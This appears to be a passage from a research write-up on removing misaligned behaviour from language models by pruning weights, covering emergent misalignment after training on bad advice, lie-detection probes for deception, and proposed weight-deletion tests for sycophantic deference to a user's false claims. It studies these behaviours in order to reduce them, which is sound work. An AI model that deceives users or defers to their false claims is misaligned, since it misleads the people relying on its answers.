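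The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. Pruning weights found with one subject often reduced the effect of training on another. Pruning random weights or the harmful-output weights did not have the same effect, so the tendency to spread misalignment across subjects seems to depend on its own set of weights. The chosen settings were allowed to lower trivia accuracy by up to 10%, so these weights may be less separate from general knowledge than the harmful-output weights are.

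For deception, the lie-detection probes described earlier show that a signal can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model depends on it when it deceives. For sycophancy, Pandey tested causation by ablating attention heads, but the ablation raised sycophancy instead of removing it. Deleting weights, as Orgad and colleagues did, would be a more direct test. A researcher could look for weights that help the model adopt a user's false claim, and exclude those it needs to answer the same questions when the user gives no opinion.

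In the control experiment on factual recall, harmful output declined along with recall, presumably because both depend on general language ability. Sycophantic deference to a mistaken user may depend on that ability too. If so, a researcher might find weights whose deletion reduces sycophancy without impairing recall, but none whose deletion impairs recall without reducing sycophancy.

Disrupting sycophancy while leaving recall intact would be only a single dissociation, so the researcher should also delete a random set of weights of the same size, and the next-highest-scoring weights, to check that sycophancy is not just easier to disrupt than recall. A developer who only wants to remove sycophancy can skip the other half of the double dissociation, but should check that recall still works after the deletion, including on questions where the user is insistent and the fact is obscure.
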